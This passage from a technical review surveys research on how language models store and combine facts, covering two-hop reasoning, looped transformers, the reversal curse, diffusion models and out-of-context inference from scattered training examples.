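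To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes to predict each attribute from the model's last layer at several points in the biography. In the model trained on one biography per person, a probe for the employer did little better than guessing until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to almost 100 percent. The model had learned to produce "Meta Platforms" from all the preceding text, including Anya's birth date, city and university, and had hardly linked it to her name.

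Next-token training doesn't favour the name as a cue when other text predicts an attribute equally well. This world has 67,200 possible birth dates, so a date alone narrows 100,000 people down to two or three, and a date with a birth city nearly always identifies one person. But a question about Anya's employer gives only her name. When the sentence order varied, only the name reliably came before the employer, and the probes could predict all six attributes right after the name. Even in the single biographies, the model did better on birth dates (33 percent), which always came straight after the name.

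How a model stores one person's facts also depends on the text about other people. One model was trained on a single biography of each person, with questions about half of the people included in its main training instead of added afterwards. It correctly answered 86.6 percent of the questions about the other half. Rewording some people's biographies also helped the model recall facts about people whose biographies had not changed.

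### Questions that need one more step

In a companion paper, Allen-Zhu and Li started with models that could recall nearly all the birth dates and majors, and fine-tuned them on questions that required a small further step. Some asked whether a person was born in an even month, or which of two people was born in a later month. For others, the researchers gave each of the 100 majors an arbitrary "luckiness" score and asked about the scores. They trained one set of models to answer directly and another to write down the relevant month or major first in half of the examples. After training on 50,000 people, accuracy on the others was as follows:

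| Question | Guessing | Direct answer | Writes the fact first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 50% | 95% | 99.5% |
| Who has the later birth month? | 54% | 86% | 99% |
| Who has the luckier major? | 50.5% | 54% | 99.6% |
| How much luckier is it? | 1% | 1% | 98% |

Allen-Zhu and Li describe the weakness as inherent to language models. The results for majors support this better than those for months. When models answered the even-month question directly, accuracy rose from 76 percent with 10,000 training people to 95 percent with 50,000. The model did learn the rule, though very slowly for one with only twelve cases. Accuracy at ranking majors stayed close to chance even with 2.5 million training examples. Models that wrote down the two majors first ranked them almost perfectly, so the scores themselves were not too hard to learn. Practice at writing the majors down did little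 to help the same models answer directly.

The models almost never answered reverse questions correctly, even when they were given all six attributes and asked only for the person's first name. Including other reverse questions and many rewordings of each biography in the training did not fix this. Accuracy improved only when the biographies themselves placed some attributes before the name. This agrees with the algebra of one-way associations, since the reworded biographies all put the name before the attributes.

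### A second copy of each fact

The even-month question has the same structure as a two-hop question, with the month as the bridge. In *Grokking of Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained models directly on two-hop questions and found that they can learn to answer new ones in one forward pass, but only after training far beyond the point at which they fit all their training examples. Accuracy on new questions stays low for a long time after that point and then rises, a pattern known as grokking.

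*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026) reuses a dataset of random facts of the form subject, relation, object, with 20 facts for each entity. The training text contains all the single facts, but only 95 percent of them appear in two-hop examples, which combine two facts. The trained model could answer new two-hop questions about facts from that 95 percent. It failed when both facts came from the remaining 5 percent, although it had learned each one separately.

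The reason is the circuit the model had learned, in which the lower layers found the bridge and the upper layers used it to find the answer. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) explains that the layers of an ordinary transformer all have different weights, so the second look-up needs its own copy of "Beth was born in Cork" in the upper layers. Only two-hop examples that use Beth's birthplace reward the model for making that copy. For a fact that never appears in such an example, a second copy would take up capacity without lowering the loss.

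This also suggests why the ability appears at all, and why it appears late. The data contained about 12.6 two-hop facts for each one-hop fact. A model that memorised them all separately would store more than 13 associations per one-hop fact, whereas the two-layer method needs only two. Earlier work that Zhang and Chen cite explains late generalisation as a competition between a circuit that memorises and one that generalises. Memorising may dominate at first because the model can learn each example independently, and the method that stores fewer associations may gradually replace it.

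By contrast, Wang and colleagues' models learned to compare attributes, including in held-out examples. A comparison also needs two look-ups, but neither depends on the result of the other, so the same layers could perform both at once from a single copy of the facts. This makes it harder to explain the failures of Allen-Zhu and Li's models on ranked majors by the lack of a second copy, especially since every major appeared in many training questions. Those models were trained on the comparisons only during later fine-tuning, which adjusted a small part of the weights, and this may have made a difference.

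Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) tracked the same kind of learning through three stages in *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* The models first memorised, then generalised to new combinations of practised facts, and finally to some combinations that included unpractised facts. According to Venuto and Venuto, the models could use an unpractised fact as the first step of a two-hop question but never as the second. This would be expected if the lower layers store every fact and the upper layers store only the practised ones.

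### People who appear only in single facts

Wang and colleagues' data consisted of symbols, so their results don't show whether varied sentences in ordinary English would help. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, tested this with 100,000 invented people, divided into two groups of 50,000. Each person had the same six attributes as in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, plus a friend and an enemy from their own group. The training text had five biographies of each person, with the wording and order varied. For the first group only, it could also include combined sentences such as "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford". The researchers fine-tuned the models on questions about three quarters of the first group, then tested them on the rest of that group and on the second group, all of them held-out entities.

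Without combined sentences in its training data, a model with 124 million parameters correctly answered 97 percent of questions about single facts but about 1 percent of two-hop questions. Adding two-hop questions to the fine-tuning raised two-hop accuracy to 8 percent for the first group but left it at 1 percent for the held-out people. Models with 354 and 774 million parameters did no better on the held-out people.

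When the training text included combined sentences in several formats, the small model correctly answered up to 76 percent of two-hop questions about the tested members of the first group. For the second group, the held-out people, accuracy stayed at 1 to 2 percent in all nine versions of the training text. A model of the same size with a Llama-style architecture reached 78 percent for the first group and also failed on the second.

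Accuracy stayed at 2 percent when all the combined sentences named the friend ("Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford"). The model can predict Delia's birth city from her name in the sentence, so it gets no practice at finding the city when her name isn't given.

The 76 percent probably overstates how much the model combined facts. Combined sentences drew on the whole first group, including the people held out for testing. The researchers left these people's two-hop questions out of the fine-tuning, but the earlier training text could still have stated the answers, in which case the model only had to recall them.

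Among the two-hop questions where the model got both single facts right, it answered only 60 percent correctly, a lower share than on the full set. A model that combined the two facts should do better on these questions, assuming that the two percentages cover comparable questions. Accuracy on three-hop questions also stayed at 1 percent. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the combined sentences taught the model associations for particular people instead of a method that works for anyone.

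### Using one copy twice

If the obstacle is the need for a second copy of the facts, one remedy is a looped transformer, which runs its layers once and then sends the result through the same layers again. Both look-ups can then use the same stored facts. Zhang and Chen tested whether looping is enough.

Zhang and Chen built two graphs, A and B, with 500 entities each and no links between them. Both graphs used the same 50 relations. Each entity had ten facts, so each graph had 5,000 single facts and 50,000 two-hop chains. The training text was in a tiny language with one sentence pattern for each type of fact. In the running example, the sentences would be "Ada's mother is Beth" and "Ada's mother's birthplace is Cork". The text contained all the single facts from both graphs and 10,000 two-hop sentences, all from graph A, so every entity in graph B was held out. They then asked the models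 to complete unseen two-hop sentences from each graph.

They compared an ordinary transformer with eight layers, a looped transformer with four layers that run twice, and DiscoLoop, a looped design that Fu and colleagues had published earlier in 2026. None of the models answered more than 1.2 percent of the questions about graph B correctly. Their accuracy was also low on new questions about graph A, where it stayed below 32 percent, so we can't conclude much from this test alone about what they could do with more training.

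With twice as many two-hop sentences and training only on answers, the looped transformer answered all the new questions about graph A but still at most 7.2 percent of those about graph B. Zhang and Chen note that looped models succeeded on held-out questions in two other studies, which used about 6.8 and 12.6 two-hop facts per single fact, compared with two or four here. A loop therefore seems to make it possible for a model to learn the skill, but does not seem to be enough on its own.

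What was missing, in Zhang and Chen's account, was a suitable cue for the second look-up. The first pass leaves the bridge as an internal vector, and the weights that find Beth's birthplace expect the embedding of the word "Beth". This is the mismatch between target and cue vectors that also appears in a single-matrix memory. Their own architecture, Baton, removes it by converting the first result back into an embedding. The most successful version under ordinary training, Baton-Q$_0$, completes "Ada's mother's birthplace is" in three steps:

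1. In the first pass, an extra vector after "Ada's mother" starts out as if the next word were "is", so the model processes it much as it would the direct question about Ada's mother.
2. The model turns this vector $h$ into probabilities $q(v\mid h)$ for every word $v$ and takes the average of the words' embeddings, weighted by those probabilities: $\phi(h)=\sum_v q(v\mid h)\,W_v$. If nearly all the probability is on "Beth", the result is nearly Beth's ordinary embedding.
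3. In the second pass, the last position reads this embedding together with "birthplace" and performs the same look-up as for "Beth's birthplace is".

The design also prevents the last position from reading back an answer it produced in the first pass. Otherwise the model could memorise the two-hop training sentences in that pass and copy the answers in the second, without using the bridge. Zhang and Chen found that DiscoLoop did this in their experiments. In two runs with a simpler sentence format, DiscoLoop answered 97 and 100 percent of the questions about graph B correctly when they blocked the copying. Fu and colleagues had reported success without blocking it, and Zhang and Chen could not determine why the results differed.

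When trained only to predict answers, Baton-Q$_0$ reached 99 percent accuracy on graph B and stayed there. When the second pass then received the bridge as an internal vector instead of an embedding, with nothing else changed, accuracy fell to 2 percent, although the first pass still identified the right bridge in at least 99.9 percent of cases. In this setting, then, having the bridge and a reusable copy of the second fact was not enough to answer correctly when the bridge was in the wrong form.

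### Training on every word

A language model learns to predict every token, whereas most controlled studies of two-hop questions train only on the answer, and this difference affected the results. Under the next-token loss, Baton-Q$_0$'s average accuracy on graph B over six runs peaked at 78 percent, then fell to 49 percent by the end of training, when individual runs ranged from 14 to 86 percent. A simpler version of Baton, which succeeded when trained on answers alone, never began to learn the task under the next-token loss, because the position that had to find Beth was also being trained to predict "birthplace".

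As Baton-Q$_0$ declined, it still answered every direct question about graph B, and its first pass still found the bridge for most two-hop questions. Inserting the correct bridge by hand raised final accuracy by at most 18 percentage points. The model had mostly lost the second step, and only for questions about graph B.

Zhang and Chen suspected that the model was memorising accidents of its training text. Suppose Beth has ten facts, but the sentences that begin "Ada's mother's" happen to continue with only two of them, her birthplace and her employer. A model can lower its loss by learning that these two words follow and the other eight do not, which has nothing to do with who Ada's mother is. Because the researchers had generated the text themselves, they could calculate exactly how much such memorising was worth. They split the loss into

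$$L=H_{\text{train}}+R+\Delta.$$

$H_{\text{train}}$ is the uncertainty that remains after a model has learned the exact frequencies in the training text. $R$ is how much a model gains by learning those frequencies, $p_{\text{train}}$, instead of more general ones, $p_{\text{ref}}$, that treat all entities alike. Only $\Delta$, which measures how the model's predictions compare with $p_{\text{ref}}$, depends on the model. In the example, $p_{\text{train}}$ gives "birthplace" and "employer" a probability of 1/2 each and $p_{\text{ref}}$ gives all ten relations 1/10, so a model gains $\log 5$, or about 1.6, on each such sentence by memorising.

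Over the whole text, $R$ was 2.03 per two-hop sentence, of which 1.37 arose at this point in the sentence. Another 0.35 arose because no two-hop sentence began with a description of a graph B entity. The model could therefore lower its next-token loss by learning that such questions don't occur.

The same split applies to the error $q-e_y$ that drives each gradient step, where $q$ is the model's prediction and $e_y$ the word that actually came next:

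$$q-e_y=(q-p_{\text{ref}})+(p_{\text{ref}}-p_{\text{train}})+(p_{\text{train}}-e_y).$$

The last term is noise from seeing one example at a time, and the middle term pulls the model towards the accidental frequencies. Zhang and Chen removed these terms by changing the targets, so that the model learned to match $p_{\text{train}}$ or $p_{\text{ref}}$ wherever the next word was uncertain:

| What the model learns to predict | Peak accuracy on graph B | Final accuracy |
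|---|---|---|
| The actual next word | 78% | 49% |
| Frequencies in the training text | 93% | 73% |
| General frequencies | 93% | 58% |
| Answers only | 99% | 99% |

Memorising accidents can't be the whole explanation, since the decline continued after Zhang and Chen removed both terms. With general frequencies as targets, removing one more target, the relation that follows "Ada's mother's", prevented the decline and gave a final accuracy of 99 percent. With actual next words as targets, the same removal raised the final accuracy only to 61 percent. Doubling the number of two-hop sentences didn't stop the decline, and neither did any single change to the optimiser's settings. Zhang and Chen do not identify the mechanism behind it.

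Stopping training early would have preserved more of the ability, but to know when to stop, a developer needs test questions about held-out entities, and would not have them for facts whose consequences nobody has written down. However, these models went through their small text 3,000 times. Developers repeat ordinary pretraining text far less, so a large model may never reach the stage at which the decline began here.

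### Success with held-out facts

Venuto and Venuto succeeded with an ordinary transformer by changing only the text. Their main experiment had 200 entities and 20 relations, with every single fact in the training data and 95 percent of the facts in two-hop examples. They also showed the model each fact a second time with a meaningless placeholder in front. This moves the fact to the place that the second step would occupy in a two-hop example:

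| | First position | Second position | Third position | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop example | Ada | mother | birthplace | Cork |
| Fact with placeholder | placeholder | Beth | birthplace | Cork |

With the additional data and long training, the model correctly answered all the two-hop questions made from held-out facts, compared with almost none without that data. The placeholder examples contained no combinations of facts, so they didn't include the answers.

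Position alone was not enough. When only the held-out facts had a placeholder and the practised facts kept their usual form, the model failed on the held-out questions. It also failed on all new two-hop questions when the training text contained placeholders but no two-hop examples. It partly succeeded when only some of the held-out facts had placeholders. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the practised facts connect the placeholder format to the two-hop skill, so that held-out facts in the same format can use it too. This remains a hypothesis because their accuracy tests don't examine the circuit directly.

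The result doesn't contradict Karmim and colleagues or Zhang and Chen, because it concerns held-out facts instead of held-out entities. With 20 facts per entity and 5 percent held out, each entity has on average one held-out fact and 19 that appear in two-hop training examples. Beth's birthplace might never have been part of a two-hop example, but her employer, school and spouse would have been, so the upper layers were trained on many examples with Beth as the bridge. They had no such training on the entities in Zhang and Chen's graph B.

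The test was also small, with about 200 held-out facts and roughly the same number of questions that combined two of them. On a larger graph with 2,000 entities and 200 relations, accuracy on held-out facts began to rise but didn't reach 100 percent within the available training time. Venuto and Venuto expect it would with longer training, but they didn't test this.

### Why did the path-star models succeed?

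These failures are surprising beside the path-star experiment, in which ordinary transformers found the right first step on arms whose edges they had seen only one at a time. The nodes on those arms were held-out entities in the same sense as the members of graph B. But the two experiments differ in several ways:

| | Path-star graph | Zhang and Chen's graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Types of link | One, without a label | 50 labelled relations |
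| Direction of the stored links | Both ways in the main tests | One way |
| Shape | Separate arms from one root | Ten random links from each entity |
| Combined training examples | Full paths for 75 percent of arms | Two-hop sentences from graph A only |
| Connection to the test items | The same root | None |

Relation labels probably matter a great deal, because closeness alone doesn't represent them. In Zhang and Chen's graphs, 100 two-hop chains start from each entity and lead to about 90 of the 500 entities. A model that knew exactly which entities are two steps from Ada would still have about 90 candidates. To choose between her mother's birthplace and her employer's founder, it has to follow the named relations in the right order.

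The shape of the graph could matter as much. A graph with random links has much less large-scale structure for the model to learn than one with separate arms. A shared root also gives the practised and held-out arms a common starting point, where the model always has to choose from the same set of neighbours. By contrast, no links connect graph A to graph B.

Direction mattered on the large path-star graphs. But the two-hop studies described here didn't add reverse sentences, so they can't show whether "Beth's child is Ada" would help a model get from Ada to Cork.

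The training examples also differ. A path-star model is trained on one task across thousands of arms, whereas a two-hop model is trained on many different pairs of relations, each with relatively few entities.

None of these studies varies all these features one at a time, so we cannot tell which of them accounts for the difference. A researcher could test this by adding labels to the edges of the path-star graph, or by adding reverse facts or a few shared entities to Zhang and Chen's graphs, leaving the rest unchanged. If labels alone made the model fail, geometric memory would be of little use for questions that name particular relations. If adding reverse facts were enough for the model to succeed, developers could fix the problem by rewriting the training text to state each fact in both directions.

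### From small models to large ones

Zhang and Chen's models had between 3 and 7 million parameters and a vocabulary of about a thousand words. A large language model has far more layers, which might hold several copies of a fact. It is also trained on combined sentences about a vast range of entities and relations. An experiment with 50 relations can't show whether that variety favours learning a general method or just memorising more answers.

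Karmim and colleagues argue that size would not change their result, because adding parameters cannot supply a missing training signal. But they only compared sizes, up to 774 million parameters, for models whose main training text had no combined sentences. They didn't train the larger models on the mixed text that had worked for the first group, so the comparison doesn't show whether a larger model that had learned the skill from that group could apply it to held-out people.

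Invented worlds also lack regularities that real facts have. Anya's university is unrelated to her birth city, but many real people study near where they grew up. A model can use such patterns to make a good guess about a combination it has never seen. Real documents also often mention related facts together. Karmim and colleagues acknowledge that this might have the same effect as combined sentences, and that their experiments can't test it.

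The strict separation between practised and held-out entities is also unusual outside experiments. A famous author's birthplace probably appears in many kinds of sentence, including some that describe the author without giving a name. A person mentioned in only two documents is more like a member of graph B. The small-model results therefore give more reason to doubt a large model's direct answers about obscure people than about famous ones. In both cases, the doubt doesn't apply when the model can write down the bridge first.

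## New facts taught to models that are already trained

The small models in these experiments were trained only on text about invented worlds. A researcher can instead fine-tune a pretrained model on a few invented facts. Because the facts are invented, the model still can't copy answers from its earlier training text. But it already stores many real facts, and that earlier text included many sentences that combine them. If small models fail only because their training text is too limited, a pretrained model should do better.

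### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, used this design to test the reverse question. They had GPT-4 invent celebrities, each with a description that fits only one person, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For 30 of these facts, every training sentence put the name before the description. For another 30, every sentence put the description first. A third group of 30 appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model had a chance to learn that such facts are reversible. Each fact came in 30 wordings. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on all of this and then asked about the first two groups in new wording:

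| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50 percent is partly due to the marking, since a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name, but the zeros are not. When the researchers gave the model a description, the right name was not significantly more probable than a random name from the training set. This held in all twelve runs, on models from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. So training on one order did not make the right answer detectably more likely in the other, as the algebra of one-way associations would predict.

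Berglund and colleagues tried different training settings, a Llama model, and a dataset of 40,000 documents, but none of these helped. They also trained Llama models on instructions of the form "Answer this question with this answer", and the models then answered over 80 percent of the questions correctly. When the instructions put the answer before the question, the models answered less than 7 percent correctly.

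A second experiment used real people and no fine-tuning. The researchers asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it was right 79 percent of the time, which gave them 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then gave GPT-4 the parent in each pair and asked for the child. It named the child in only 33 percent of cases, even though they counted a success if any of ten attempts was right. For instance, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son when given her name.

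This experiment is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often the parent came first in GPT-4's training text. GPT-4 may also have learned to avoid answering questions about private individuals. That can't be the whole explanation, since Llama models without such training also found the parent much more easily than the child.

Berglund and colleagues describe this as a failure to learn from a pattern in the training text. People often state a fact in both orders, so a good learner that has seen one order should expect the other. They are cautious about calling it a failure of deduction, because a language model learns to predict what people write and could in principle have inferred the reverse fact without producing it.

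### Marcus's reading, and the comparison with people

Soon after the paper appeared, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of neural networks, connected it to an argument that Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made against such networks in 1988. They held that thought is systematic, meaning that a creature that can think of *a* in relation to *b* can also think of *b* in relation to *a*. Marcus had argued in a 2001 book that networks without explicit variables can't extend a universal rule beyond the range of their training examples. A program with variables can apply the rule "if *x* is the mother of *y*, then *y* is a child of *x*" to any two names. In his view, language models are "pointillistic", because their answers depend on the exact wording of the question and on what the training set contained.

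People have a similar weakness. Most of us are slower to recite the alphabet backwards, and psychologists have repeatedly found that people recall sequences better in the order they learned them. Marcus rejects this as a defence of the models, since nobody would accept a slow and inaccurate calculator because people are slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. Berglund and colleagues say they know of no human effect as stark as the one they found. Much of the research on people also concerns sequences such as strings of digits, which have no meaning to help with recall. The comparison doesn't explain an accuracy of zero, but it does count against treating one failed reverse question as proof that a system doesn't understand a fact. Elga and Rayo's Jack, who knows Beatrice Ogden's apartment but can't say who lives there, would fail too.

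Marcus's diagnosis doesn't easily explain why networks with no explicit variables can reverse a fact given in the prompt. When Berglund and colleagues put the statement in the prompt and asked GPT-3 to reverse it, even the smallest model was right at least 96 percent of the time, though the models had never seen the names before. Marcus knew of similar results with GPT-4 and considered them template matching. He objects that an abstraction that works in one context should carry over to another. It is still disputed why a model can perform an operation on facts in its prompt but not on facts stored in its weights. Part of the answer must lie in how the model was trained, because changing the training changes the result.

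### Training in both directions

The most direct remedy is to supply the missing order. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on every text twice, once as written and once backwards, but kept chosen strings such as names intact. "Ada's mother is Beth Jones" would become something like "Beth Jones is mother Ada's". These models did far better on reversal tasks than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computation. Golovneva and colleagues argue that a larger corpus would not remove the need for this, because most facts appear rarely and there will always be many that nobody has stated in both orders.

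Other remedies change what the model has to predict. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model trained partly by filling in blanks. After both learned facts about invented people, GLM got about 80 percent of the questions right in one reversal task, while Llama got none right. A new fine-tuning method, BICO, raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points.

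Diffusion language models take this further. They start from a text in which every word is hidden and fill in the words over several steps, using the context on both sides rather than writing from left to right. They suffer much less from the reversal curse. The usual explanation is that training sometimes hides "Ada" in "Ada's mother is Beth", so the model has to recover Ada from Beth. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, point out that this explanation is incomplete, because practice with one arrangement of the words need not help with another. Beth stands to the right of the blank in that training example but to its left in the question "Beth is the mother of ___".

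They fill the gap for a model with one layer. If the blank is at position $i$ and the word $B$ at position $j$, then $B$ adds

$$\alpha_{i,j}\,Y_{A,B}$$

to the score for $A$. The number $Y_{A,B}$ measures how strongly $B$ supports $A$ and doesn't depend on where either word stands. The attention weight $\alpha_{i,j}$ does depend on position, and it controls how much of that support reaches the blank. Training on "___ is B" raises $Y_{A,B}$, and the reverse question then uses the same number with a different attention weight. Jeon and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, the attention scores for the two arrangements are positively correlated. A position that attends to Beth in one order therefore tends to attend to her in the other. Two large diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, behaved in ways consistent with this account.

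The model uses $Y_{B,A}$ to predict Beth from Ada and a separate number, $Y_{A,B}$, to predict Ada from Beth. Diffusion training raises both because it sometimes hides one name and sometimes the other.

### One fact or two entries?

In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (April 2026), Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry asked whether these remedies give a model one fact that it can use in both directions, or just make it store the fact again for the second direction. They studied BERT, an older model that learns by filling in blanks, and Gemma 3, a next-token model. They trained Gemma on a copy of each text with words hidden, followed by the complete text. To predict the name at the start of the complete text, the model has to work it out from the description in the first copy. For one dataset, they instead trained small models from scratch. Many facts in the training data appeared in both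 orders, but the test facts appeared in only one.

| Dataset | Filling in blanks | Next-token with hidden words | Either method, first name never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic facts (trained from scratch) | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Ordinary next-token training stayed near zero on these reversals. The last column shows that the improvement depended on training the model to predict the item that came first in the sentence. Without this, accuracy fell to zero, no matter how much of the rest of the sentence the model had to reconstruct from context on both sides.

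Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the activity in the feed-forward layers at the point where the model gives its answer. If the two directions shared one representation, the activity for a fact and its reverse should be more similar than the activity for unrelated facts. It was barely more similar, if at all. They also trained a probe to recognise the step from a fact to its reverse, in case the model used a standard transformation between them. In Gemma, the probe couldn't distinguish that step from the step to an unrelated fact. In BERT, it confused reversals with other facts about the same entity.

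They conclude that both methods probably store two entries. The comparison used only 20 facts, and the probe could detect only linear transformations. Some distance between the vectors is also unavoidable, because one has to produce "Ada" and the other "Beth". But the conclusion is consistent with the algebra and with the one-way edits that Meng and colleagues had to make twice. It also gives some support to Marcus, since a model that needs practice in each direction has not learned the general rule as he means it.

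The identity statements of Ma and colleagues are at most a partial exception, although they avoid reversed sentences and keep the ordinary training objective. Adding the simple version, "The name of Alice is Alice", never taught a pretrained model to reverse anything. The method worked only when they rewrote the statement as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", which makes Alice the answer to a question about a wife. Repeating the forward fact six times also helped.

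In this version, the model had learned that the name of Alice's husband is Bob, that the name of Bob is Bob, and that the wife of Alice's husband is Alice. Because "Alice's husband" and "Bob" shared an answer to the name question, the model could infer that they also shared an answer to the wife question. It correctly answered that Bob's wife is Alice about half the time. It also picked up a competing habit of copying the name in the question, which produced the answer that Bob's wife is Bob. Accuracy fell sharply with the length of the names, from almost 100 percent when the "names" were one-token numbers to about 50 percent for two-token names and 10 percent for three-token names. It is hard to describe a method this sensitive to name length as learning what marriage is, but it does produce an answer that no training sentence stated.

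### Chaining two new facts

The two-hop question needs more than a second entry, because the model has to use the answer to one look-up as the cue for another. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested this on Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented 693 chains of two facts, such as "Russ's spouse is Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 of these, the training data also included the two-hop question, answered both with and without written reasoning, so that the model could learn the skill. For the other 243, it included only the single facts. Each question came in 30 wordings.

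All the models learned the individual facts, and they answered new two-hop questions well when they could write out the intermediate step. Without it, they did no better than chance. In the two models where the researchers could check, the right city was never more probable during training than a random city from the test set. Pretraining on trillions of tokens, including sentences that combine facts, had not taught these models a general method for combining two new facts without writing out the intermediate step.

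Balesni and colleagues tried two ways of fixing this failure inside the model. If a model stored the fact about Hay's birthplace in an earlier layer than the fact about Russ's spouse, it couldn't use them in the right order. This alone couldn't bring accuracy down to chance, because with facts spread evenly over the layers, about half the chains would be in the right order by luck. They still tried forcing the order by training only the lower layers on the spouse facts and only higher layers on the birthplace facts, but the model failed again. They also rewarded the model for representing Hay at the right place in the middle of the network. It learned to do this for the training questions, but not for new ones.

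Llama did answer some two-hop questions without written reasoning when both facts in a chain appeared in the same training document, or when the facts were in the prompt, mixed with those from ten other chains. The success with shared documents may not involve chaining, because if "Showing" regularly follows "Russ" in a document, next-token training links the two directly.

The most informative experiment combined a new fact with an old one from pretraining. The researchers taught Llama that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. Over 17 such datasets, the model recalled the new facts over 99 percent of the time and the old ones about 65 percent of the time, and it answered about 20 percent of the two-hop questions. It would have answered about 64 percent if it had combined the facts whenever it could recall both, so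 it missed most of the combinations it could have made. But it couldn't have memorised the answers it got right, because nobody had ever written about Nadia, and guessing would have produced far fewer correct answers.

Balesni and colleagues suspect the same mismatch that Zhang and Chen removed in their small models, in which the model learns Hay as an output in one sentence and as an input in the other, and nothing in training makes the two forms match. They admit that this doesn't explain why combining a new fact with an old one is easier. Pretraining may have already made the two forms of a familiar item such as Scala compatible, because so many sentences used it as a bridge, while no earlier sentences did the same for Hay. Their experiments don't test this possibility.

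### Where the ability to use a new fact comes from

*Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) gives a more detailed account of this kind of success. After fine-tuning on "John Doe lives in Tokyo", a model may correctly say that people in John Doe's city speak Japanese. During fine-tuning, gradient descent writes the new fact into the weights without any information about which questions will come later. It must still store the fact in a way that lets the forward pass find it at test time and use it to produce the answer.

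Feng and colleagues divide the work among three groups of components, where a component is an attention head or a feed-forward layer. Informative components hold the new fact as a change in their weights. Upstream components turn the question into a cue that brings the fact out, here a representation of John Doe. Downstream components take what comes out, Tokyo, and convert it into "Japanese". An early draft, *How do language models generalize to implications of facts*, describes how to identify each group. To find the informative components, for example, one takes the original model, gives a single component $C$ its new weights $W'_C$, and measures the effect on the score $R$ for the right answer:

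$$I_C = R[W_C \leftarrow W'_C]-R.$$

If the score goes up, that component's new weights contain something useful for answering the question. The test for a downstream component keeps its original weights but gives it the input it would receive in the fine-tuned model. An upstream component should affect the answer more once the later layers have their new weights.

The researchers ran these tests on OLMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using 20 real cities and 20 invented people. In one dataset the new fact came first in the chain, as with John Doe and Tokyo. In the other it came second, so the model learned to associate a city with a person and then had to name that person when the question mentioned only a landmark in the city. Over eight passes through the facts, the right answers to both kinds of question rose in the model's ranking.

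The new facts were stored at two sites. A site in early layers supported the chains that began with the new fact, and one in late layers supported the chains that ended with it. This fits the fixed order in which a forward pass runs its layers. The late site also means that ordinary fine-tuning on single facts can put a fact in a late layer, whereas the models trained from scratch seemed to need two-hop examples to store facts there.

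The proposal is that a model acquires upstream and downstream components in pretraining, when it trains on a consequence of facts it has already learned. Suppose the model has learned that Ada's mother is Beth and that Beth was born in Cork, and the next document states that Ada's mother was born in Cork. A circuit that reads out the two stored facts would then lower the loss, so gradient descent can strengthen it. If that document comes before the two facts, the weights contain nothing for such a circuit to read, and the model can only memorise the sentence. Once the circuit exists, it can also work on facts learned later, as long as training stores them in the same way.

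Feng and colleagues tested this by continuing OLMo's pretraining with a new kind of consequence. When all the facts came after their consequences, the model failed to draw that kind of consequence from other facts, as they had predicted. They also subtracted one set of weights from another to isolate what the model had learned about using facts. Adding this difference to another version of the model transferred the ability to draw this kind of consequence, but not the particular consequences from training. That would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised individual consequences.

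The account is promising, but the evidence is narrow. As Balesni and colleagues note, the experiments all link people to cities. Measuring how high the right answer ranks among 20 candidates is also an easier test than asking the model to produce it. The account also doesn't yet explain why models don't combine two new facts. In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that models had trouble using fine-tuned knowledge in multi-step reasoning even after training on similar examples.

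### Inferring what scattered examples have in common

Models do much better at a different kind of inference, in which they combine evidence from many training examples. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on examples that each gave a small piece of evidence about something that no example stated. In one of five tasks, the examples gave the distances between real cities and a city identified only by a code name. In another, they gave individual inputs and outputs of an unnamed function. After training, the models could identify the city or function and use that information in new kinds of question, without writing out any reasoning.

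Suppose the examples in the city task put the unknown city about 1,050 kilometres from Madrid, 880 from Berlin and 1,100 from Rome. The distance to Madrid alone would fit any place on a circle around it, but only Paris fits all three distances. No document in the fine-tuning data identifies the city as Paris, and the three distances may be thousands of examples apart. A model that outputs "Paris" has therefore combined several pieces of training data with its knowledge of geography.

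Treutlein and colleagues call this inductive out-of-context reasoning, and GPT-4 did it better than GPT-3.5. Out-of-context reasoning means drawing a conclusion from facts in the weights, without having the facts in the prompt or writing out the steps. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) lists some related findings. Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to behave in a certain way could describe that behaviour when asked, although the training data only contained examples of it. In other experiments, models learned which sources in their training data were reliable, and then absorbed more from those sources than from the others.

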